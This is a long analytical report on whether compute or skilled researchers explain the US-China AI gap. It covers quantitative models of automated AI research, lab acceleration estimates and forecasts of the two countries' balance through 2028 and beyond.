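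By 2026 Liang was apparently putting much more weight on compute. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dates his remarks to an investor meeting in May and the leak to 23 July. The news service Yicai saw minutes of the meeting, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes Liang as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." According to the minutes, he attributed the differences in talent, models and applications to compute. Money had become a problem too. He said that even all of DeepSeek's new funding wouldn't pay to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

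DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Bloomberg hadn't verified the leaked transcript either, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Liang suspended a later funding round, partly because online reports of his comments frustrated him. His reaction makes it more likely that he said something similar, though not that every figure is right.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. According to the minutes, DeepSeek got its results with about a twentieth of the compute of leading American companies and had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. OpenAI was using nearly 90 times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and even SpaceXAI was using about 30 times as many. The "twentieth" probably refers to something narrower, such as training compute. The minutes also place DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, while its V4 paper estimates three to six months. The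 paper's estimate was based only on reasoning tests, which may explain the difference, but DeepSeek also had an incentive to describe to investors a large gap that more compute would close.

In the fuller transcript that Momentum Works translated, Liang mentioned limits that chips wouldn't remove. He said that time, rather than money or chips, limited the supply of high-quality labelled data, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. He expected the shortage of AI talent to pass within two or three years as more people trained. He also said exploratory research needed ideas and very few chips. But DeepSeek's researchers can pursue their own projects only "as long as there is compute available", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

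### Three views from a Beijing summit

Other leading Chinese researchers publicly discussed the gap with the United States at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. A remark there by Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), has been widely quoted in different versions. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he says that the gap "might still be widening". Epoch AI quotes a translation in which it may be "actually widening", while in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* he says only that it may not have narrowed.

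Epoch AI cites Tang's remark in a discussion of the compute gap, but he gave a different reason for it. Most American models are closed, he said, so China's success with open ones had made its developers feel better than they should. Later that day he called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence, and argued for getting more out of each unit of resources. His remark isn't evidence that chips caused the gap, though his pessimism is fairly credible, because Z.ai had just listed in Hong Kong and its shareholders would have preferred to hear that the gap was closing.

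Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, blamed a shortage of compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much, and said that Qwen used most of its compute to meet existing commitments while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research. The top of his range is far above the five- to eightfold national gap estimated from chip counts, though he may have been comparing labs rather than countries. His point about commitments may not apply to every Chinese lab. MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times as much on research compute in 2025 as on inference, but they don't have Alibaba's cloud customers.

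Lin also said that Qwen's team lacked the computing power to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it built one with 1.8 billion for testing ideas. He saw some benefit in scarcity, because labs with plenty of chips have less reason to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. But he put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at 20%, and considered that optimistic.

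Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He named chip production as one of China's main obstacles but thought attitudes mattered more. He said China has many strong researchers who can reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works, but too few who will bet on an unproven one. His comparison is more valuable because he had worked in both countries. The two obstacles may be connected, since a lab that needs nearly all its chips for its customers has few left for experiments that might fail.

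### Interests and nearby shortages

Researchers and lab heads notice the shortage they can't fix themselves. A Chinese lab can hire good graduates within months but can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so its head is likely to name chips as the main limit even if better researchers would help just as much. A professor with access to a university cluster may lose students to companies that pay several times as much, and will say the problem is a lack of people. Both could be right about what limits their own work without knowing what explains the gap between two countries.

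Lab heads also have an incentive to blame chips, because doing so deflects criticism from their own staff and strengthens the case for more investment or looser export controls. American executives raising money for data centres likewise have an incentive to call compute decisive. Given these incentives, Liang's 2024 remark deserves more weight than the leaked minutes, although he would have benefited from looser controls then too.

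Self-reports are particularly poor at measuring how large an effect is. In a survey by METR (2026) of how much AI tools had raised the value of people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects its staff were thinking of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. The survey's respondents were judging tools they already used, whereas Forethought's interviewees had to imagine a workforce 900 times larger.

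## What changes when AI does the research

Labs have so far had to hire people to get more research labour, because AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job. If it could, labs could run more copies of an AI system instead. Computing power would then supply the researchers as well as their experiments, and a country's supply of skilled people would matter less, though how much less depends on several assumptions.

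### Research labour from chips

Whitfill and Wu write a lab's total research labour, L, as

L = H + AK/c.

H is the number of human researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, K is inference compute, and c is the effective compute needed to run one automated researcher. A lab can therefore run AK/c automated researchers. Doubling its chips doubles that number, and so does doubling algorithmic efficiency, because each automated researcher then needs half as many chips. The equation assumes that an automated researcher can fully replace a human one and that all inference compute goes into research. If a lab uses only a tenth of its inference compute for research, c is effectively ten times as large.

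*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. OpenAI could therefore run

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million automated researchers.

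The paper's estimate of 20 million could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading labs employ thousands of human researchers. Hiring another 5,000 would add 0.025% to a workforce of 20 million.

The estimate is probably too high in practice. It would hold only if OpenAI stopped serving customers and an AI system as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's systems. If an automated researcher needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate would fall to 2 million, which is still hundreds of times the research staff of any lab.

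A workforce of 20 million AI researchers would be very short of chips for experiments. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if all of those chips ran experiments and none ran the researchers, each AI researcher would have less than a tenth of a chip, while 5,000 human researchers would have about 350 each.

### The two countries with automated researchers

In the earlier example, country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, and country B has 1 unit of compute and 1.2 units of researchers. Suppose that AI can now do all research work, that both countries have the same models, and that both use the same share of their chips to run automated researchers. Suppose also that this share is enough to run ten units of automated researchers for every unit of compute a country owns. Then

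country A: L = 1 + 10 × 10 = 101,
country B: L = 1.2 + 10 × 1 = 11.2.

When AI does the research, country A goes from having 17% less research labour than country B to having nine times as much. It still has ten times as much compute for experiments. Under constant returns to scale, nine times as much of both inputs would give nine times the output, and ten times as much of both would give ten times. This puts country A's research output between 9 and 10 times country B's, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). With human researchers alone, the ratio could be anything from about 0.8 to 10, depending on σ and on which country was short of which input.

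The exact ratio depends on how much automated research labour each unit of compute supports. If it supported one unit, country A would have 11 units of labour and country B 2.2, a ratio of 5. If it supported 100, the ratio would be 9.9.

The value of σ still affects how fast both countries advance. If σ is below 1, the compute available for experiments limits the pace of research, no matter how many automated researchers a country runs. But country A has ten times as much of that compute, so this limit slows both countries without closing the gap between them.

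### Unequal models and unequal uses of chips

The assumption that both countries have equally good models is doubtful, since Chinese models are some months behind. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year and country B is three months behind, B's chips can run only 64% as many automated researchers as they could with country A's models. A's lead in research labour then grows from 9-fold to 13-fold.

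A delay in getting the first fully capable automated researcher would matter more. Until country B had one, it would have only 1.2 units of labour, all of it human, against country A's 101. With equal weights and a σ of 1, country A would do 29 times as much research as country B in that period.

Better software could also help country B. If its automated researchers needed a third as much compute, it would have 31.2 units of labour, and country A's lead in output would fall to 5.7-fold at a σ of 1. Human researchers' work could therefore still matter even if AI later replaced them, because their efficiency gains would benefit every automated researcher. Country B would lose this advantage if country A copied the methods. Country B could also get models as good as country A's by downloading open weights or stealing closed ones, but the difference in chips would remain.

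Countries may also split their chips differently between research and serving customers. Suppose country A serves so many customers that the share of its chips left for research is half of country B's. Country A's lead in experimental compute falls to 5 times, and its lead in output falls to between 4.6 and 5 times. A government with few chips could gain a lot by directing them to research, although its labs would lose revenue that could buy more chips.

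How a lab divides its research compute between experiments and automated researchers matters less. With equal weights and a σ of 1, an even split is best if we ignore the human staff. A lab that put 90% into one use and 10% into the other would still produce 60% as much research as it would with an even split.

### Tasks that only people can do

Relaxing the assumption of full automation returns the most value to people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Even with unlimited compute for automated researchers, total research labour can't exceed

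H ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

The limit is 5.9 times what the people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. The limit is proportional to the number of people, so it is 20% higher in country B than in country A.

Tadepalli's formula can be applied to the two countries, again with ten units of automated researchers for each unit of compute.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Country A's research labour ÷ country B's | What an extra researcher adds in country A (1 = without AI) |
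|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 5 |
| 75% | 2.4 | 17 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 23 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 1 |

When AI can do half the tasks, ten times as many chips give country A only 10% more research labour, because both countries have nearly all the automated labour they can use. Their progress then depends on how quickly people finish the other half. An extra researcher works only on those remaining tasks and so adds five times as much as before. This multiple peaks at about 25, when AI can do roughly 85% of the tasks, and falls back to 1 when AI can do them all. Skilled people could therefore be most valuable shortly before AI can do all the research, at which point they would make almost no difference.

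These ratios cover only research labour. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, in which country A keeps its tenfold lead throughout. The model also assumes that people can move freely to the tasks AI can't do. But a country might have many good programmers and few people who can judge which research direction is worth a year's work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that human work could shift toward checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly, which requires another set of skills.

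The period in which people gain value might be short. To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, the share of work that only people can do would fall from 50% to 8% in about nine months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the same fall would take nearly two years. It could take longer if real research includes a larger share of tasks that are hard for AI than METR's set of software tasks does.

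Cunningham and colleagues describe another way partial automation could speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, no human or automated researcher could more than double its speed on that chip.

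### Losses from parallel work

Twenty million researchers working at once would often try the same ideas. Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for this with an exponent, λ, which is 1 when there is no duplication. If λ is 0.5, a country with ten times the research effort improves its methods only 3.2 times as fast. Duplication therefore shrinks country A's advantage, but human researchers don't gain much from it, because it reduces the return on human and automated labour alike. It mainly favours whoever divides up the work better.

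Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Researchers could shorten the run by making training more efficient, or avoid it by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, but according to the paper, it is unclear how far either approach can go. If such delays determine how fast AI progresses, the numbers of chips and researchers would both matter less than the examples suggest.

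### How much research AI already does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

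The second figure is more useful here, because writing code is only part of research. An engineer who no longer types code may still spend the day deciding what the code should do. If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks, then under Tadepalli's formula the gain in research labour would be at most about 2.2-fold, even with unlimited inference compute. The true limit is probably higher, since AI also speeds up work it can't finish alone.

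Other measures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't always mean more progress. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. This is direct evidence of chips doing work people used to do, but OpenAI gave no starting level, and a 100-fold rise from 0.01% would reach only 1%. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking capital's share of research spending, which would better show whether chips are replacing staff.

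METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to measure AI's effect on the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that on well-specified tasks the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which growth has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

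So far AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, according to Globaia's summary of METR's findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

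Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold. It is harder to establish that AI caused the speedup. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup carries substantial uncertainty.

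### Whether AI has better judgement than people

If people remain essential, it will most likely be because they choose better research directions. But AI beat the human experts at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal study, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate comparison of research decisions at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

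An outstanding researcher can direct only a few projects, but once a model had the same skill, a lab with enough chips could use it in every team. A country with many excellent researchers would then lose part of its advantage over any country with access to the model.

The evidence that AI can do research is strongest where feedback is quick and success is easy to measure. Good judgement about open-ended proposals is hard even to define. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests the ability to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Its designers discarded many unclear cases, yet they estimate that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time. AI also has weaknesses in more routine work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

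### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Labs now keep up their pace partly by adding chips and staff every year. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress even without more chips or staff. A country that reached this stage could keep accelerating with the chips it already had, and a country that started with more chips could move further ahead without buying any.

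Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1.

For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. They assume that efficiency and inputs both triple every year, which makes the return 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on the relationship between models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle quantity, the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

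To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, the gain is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

Both numbers could easily be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9% and the gap disappears. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. Engineering productivity also isn't the same as research effort, which depends on experimental compute too. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic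 was still below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

### Returns to research effort

A related calculation concerns what would happen after full automation. Better software would let a lab run more automated researchers, but further improvements would become harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down if r is below 1.

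In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. They used the number of people publishing in each area as a proxy for research labour. Compute was growing rapidly over the same period, so they may have credited researchers with gains that depended on larger training runs. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

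The paper uses these estimates in a simple model of software quality, A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β), with r = λ ÷ β.

β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. If λ were 0.7 and β half its estimated value, r would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The model also ignores bottlenecks from experimental compute and data.

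A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent the acceleration altogether. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and research labour are poor substitutes (σ below 1), extra automated researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress would then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause an explosion. In that case, chips would limit progress even in a country with unlimited research labour.

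If there is no such bottleneck, a lead in compute becomes a growing lead in software. In the same model, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips would take ten times as long to reach any given level of software if λ were 1, and 3.2 times as long if λ were 0.5. These figures assume that both countries start with equally good software and that the country with fewer chips copies nothing. In practice it could learn from the leader, so the difference would be smaller.

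### Cheaper or more capable AI researchers

In most of these models, a better automated researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all.

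For acceleration to sustain itself, AI researchers have to become both more efficient and more capable, and fast enough. If they only need less compute to run, progress is eventually limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If they only become more capable, they have a larger share of the work to do, but the same chips can't run more of them. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and each must exceed 1. The 95% intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, both include values below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't be used to test whether experimental compute would be a bottleneck.

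The two kinds of improvement affect the balance between countries differently. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and automated researchers become ten times cheaper in both countries. Research labour grows by 31% in country B but by only 6% in country A, which already had almost all the automated labour it could use. Country B, which has more people, would then have more research labour than country A.

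Suppose instead that AI researchers become more capable, and can do 75% of the tasks at the same cost. Research labour rises about fourfold in country A, because its spare chips can take over work that used to wait for people, but only doubles in country B. A country such as the UAE, which is buying many chips but has few researchers, would therefore gain more from capable AI researchers than from cheap ones, provided it had access to the models and could run them on its own chips.

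## Forecasts of the balance between the United States and China

When AI systems do the research, a country with more chips gets more research labour as well as more experiments. Several forecasters conclude that the United States will widen its lead over China within a few years. This hasn't yet shown up on general tests, where China's lag has hardly changed since October 2025.

Two forecasts from 2025 pointed in opposite directions, and neither has come true so far. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim forecast that China would probably match American models that year. China came close but did not match them. In July 2025, CNAS predicted that the gap should widen if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China. CNAS gave no date, so its forecast may still be right.

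### "Why America Wins"

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Critics thought this underrated Chinese talent. The group's reply, *Why America Wins*, published sometime between April and November 2025, made the fullest case for computing power, arguing that "it all comes down to compute".

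The group expected each country's share of the world's chips to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. By these figures, Chinese companies were adding less than a sixth as much compute.

| Quantity | *Why America Wins* | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
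| American share of AI compute | 75% in 2024 | 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 |
| Chinese share | 15% in 2024 | About 10% supplied, 9–14% usable |
| Google's share | About 15% | About a quarter owned, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's share | 5–10% | About 9% used, end of 2025 |
| China's lag | 3–6 months through 2028 | 3–4 months on general tests, up to 10 on private ones |

Most of these figures have held up, though the 15% for China now looks high. The group supported it with a survey of known computing clusters, which covers only a small part of the world's capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by a co-author of the scenario, later put the American advantage at tenfold and growing.

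The group gives three reasons why having more researchers wouldn't keep China from falling behind. First, labs constantly learn each other's methods, so neither country can get far ahead in algorithms. Second, the United States recruits from the whole world. Third, researchers need chips to test their ideas. To support this, the group cites its own model of automated research, in which a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times as fast. It argues that on that scale, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers".

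That conclusion doesn't follow. If progress rises as a constant power of research labour, the exponent is about 0.47, since 1,000^0.47 ≈ 25. Two to four times as many researchers would then make Chinese progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. If compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53, a fivefold lead in chips would make American progress 2.4 times as fast. China would therefore advance at roughly 60% to 80% of the American pace, compared with 42% without the advantage in talent. A better objection is that no current count gives China anything like four times as many researchers.

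If methods leak, some of what American automated researchers discover will reach China too, which also weakens the case for compute. The group expects both countries to tighten security, but not enough to stop the leaks by 2027–28.

Its forecast depends on AI taking over research while China is still short of chips. A clear rise in China's share of compute before then would count against the forecast, as would a Chinese lab taking a general lead with several times less compute than its American rivals.

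### If China pooled its chips

The AI Futures Project attributes the short lag to the way both countries divide their chips among companies. In its view, the compute in a single project is what matters. The Washington think tank CSIS agrees in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that concentrated compute matters more than national totals.

In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them into one national project, which gives that project 10% of the world's compute. American companies stay separate, but the largest has 15–20%, so the United States keeps a modest lead.

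The figures for the end of 2025 suggest that pooling would have done more for China than that. Chinese labs could use perhaps 1.8 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of which is 1.2 to 1.9 million. OpenAI, the largest American user, had about 1.7 million. A Chinese national project could therefore have been about as large as the biggest American one.

It would have been hard to build, though. The higher figure includes about a million chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Beijing can't simply reassign these chips, and the firms may lose access to them under the American rule on remote access. Chinese companies would also have had to give up chips that serve paying customers. And the largest American labs' compute is growing fast.

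Chinese labs showed little sign of pooling their chips in 2026, when DeepSeek was hiring for its own data centre and Moonshot was renting chips for itself. If the labs are still competing for hardware at the end of 2027, this part of the scenario will have been wrong. An order moving chips from Alibaba or Huawei to a single lab would be strong evidence that it was right.

CSIS thought China had enough chips to match an American training run that used about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected this to get harder by 2030, when training one frontier model might take millions of chips. That forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow as they have, and Anthropic's recent models are some evidence that they won't. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Huawei's Horinger site could in principle do that much computation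 in about two months with its chips running at a quarter of their rated speed. China's chip shortage matters more for running experiments and automated researchers than for training a single model.

### Automated researchers in 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

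The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues projected the trend forward using several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 8%.

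The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that figure to 75%. The group's forecast dates also move a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

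The new forecast assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up and that the speed-up will last. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's score on its capability index has been rising by about 29 points a year. The forecast would look wrong if that rate fell back to its earlier level of about 15, or if leading labs still depended on human researchers at the end of 2027.

Epoch AI made a more cautious forecast in April 2026. It said that the compute gap between China and the United States was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, but that automated research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

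A constant lag in months could hide a widening gap in scores. On Anthropic's index, a three-month lag equals about 4 points when scores rise by 15 points a year, but about 7 when they rise by 29. This is only an illustration, because the index covers Anthropic's own models. But if the leaders really have doubled their pace, China can't have stayed three months behind without speeding up as well. It would count against Epoch AI's forecast if the gap in scores stayed the same while AI did more and more of the research at American labs.

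Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. With equally good models, the American lab would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide among many workers. If the Chinese lab copied nothing, it would fall nearly six months further behind every year.

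Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for the sake of safety, arguing in part that each American lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. The figures for the end of 2025 don't support that claim about compute, since half of China's usable stock was at least 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what OpenAI was using.

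Parrack also warns that the American lead means little if China can distil the models or steal their weights. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights too. China's remaining disadvantage would then be its shortage of chips.

### Later dates and partial automation

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, as Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

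Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI can do all the research, such self-improvement will more likely than not greatly accelerate progress. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify that much confidence. The best evidence against Erdil would be a lab whose progress kept accelerating while its stock of chips stayed the same, but no leading lab is likely to stop buying chips.

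The balance between the two countries depends heavily on when the acceleration comes. The AI Futures Project itself says China will be in a strong position if it doesn't come until the 2030s, because China may make its own advanced chips by then. If Erdil is right about 2040, compute could still decide which country leads, but China might have more of it.

Slow or partial automation would also keep people scarce, and therefore valuable, for longer. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits the jobs they can automate, though Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. Anthropic's figures suggest that automation will not take long, since the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose quickly in 2026. If that share levelled off well below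 100% for several years, the case for talent as the deciding factor would be much stronger.

A shortage of researchers wouldn't necessarily favour China. Dan Wang points out in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more compute there. A country with more chips can therefore attract some of the researchers it lacks, provided it lets them in.

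### Chinese chips and electricity

How long China stays short of chips depends mostly on its own factories. The AI Futures Project expected SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, to still be catching up in 2027–28 because it lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The group thought China might produce significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls was mediocre. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s.

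Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also expect the gap to last. Huawei plans to make each chip faster, connect many more chips into one system and improve the software that keeps them in use. Somala and Bye think this will help a lot by 2030 but won't be enough to catch Nvidia. Huawei now produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. To reach even half of Nvidia's output in four years, it would have to almost quadruple its output each year if Nvidia doubled its output each year.

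These forecasts depend on export controls continuing to work and on China being unable to replace the missing equipment soon. A Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine in commercial use, or several years in which Huawei's output grew much faster than Nvidia's, would be evidence against them. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 until at least 2028, a forecast that can be checked sooner with satellite images.

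Forecasts of rented compute are less certain. In October 2026, the ServerNews article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cited a projection that the compute China rents abroad would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The United States announced its rule on remote access three weeks later, so the projection now depends on how strictly officials enforce the rule.

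China has the advantage in electricity, but the AI Futures Project doubts that this will matter by 2028. A country needs power only for the chips it has, and the project expects American companies to find enough for theirs. The Carnegie Endowment is less confident about the American lead, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter limits. China's advantage would start to matter if large numbers of American chips sat in warehouses for lack of power. Until then, cheap electricity mainly helps China run less efficient chips.

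Anthropic also argues that the balance in 2028 will depend on policy. In one of its two scenarios, democracies build a commanding lead by tightening controls on chips and disrupting distillation, and in the other China stays close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from both measures. Its argument would look weak if the controls tightened and China's lag still didn't grow.

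### When compute grows more slowly

All these forecasts assume that more compute brings faster progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what happens if compute grows more slowly. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C), yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help.

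If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If C grows at the same rate as E, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Based on OpenAI's planned spending, which slows around 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.
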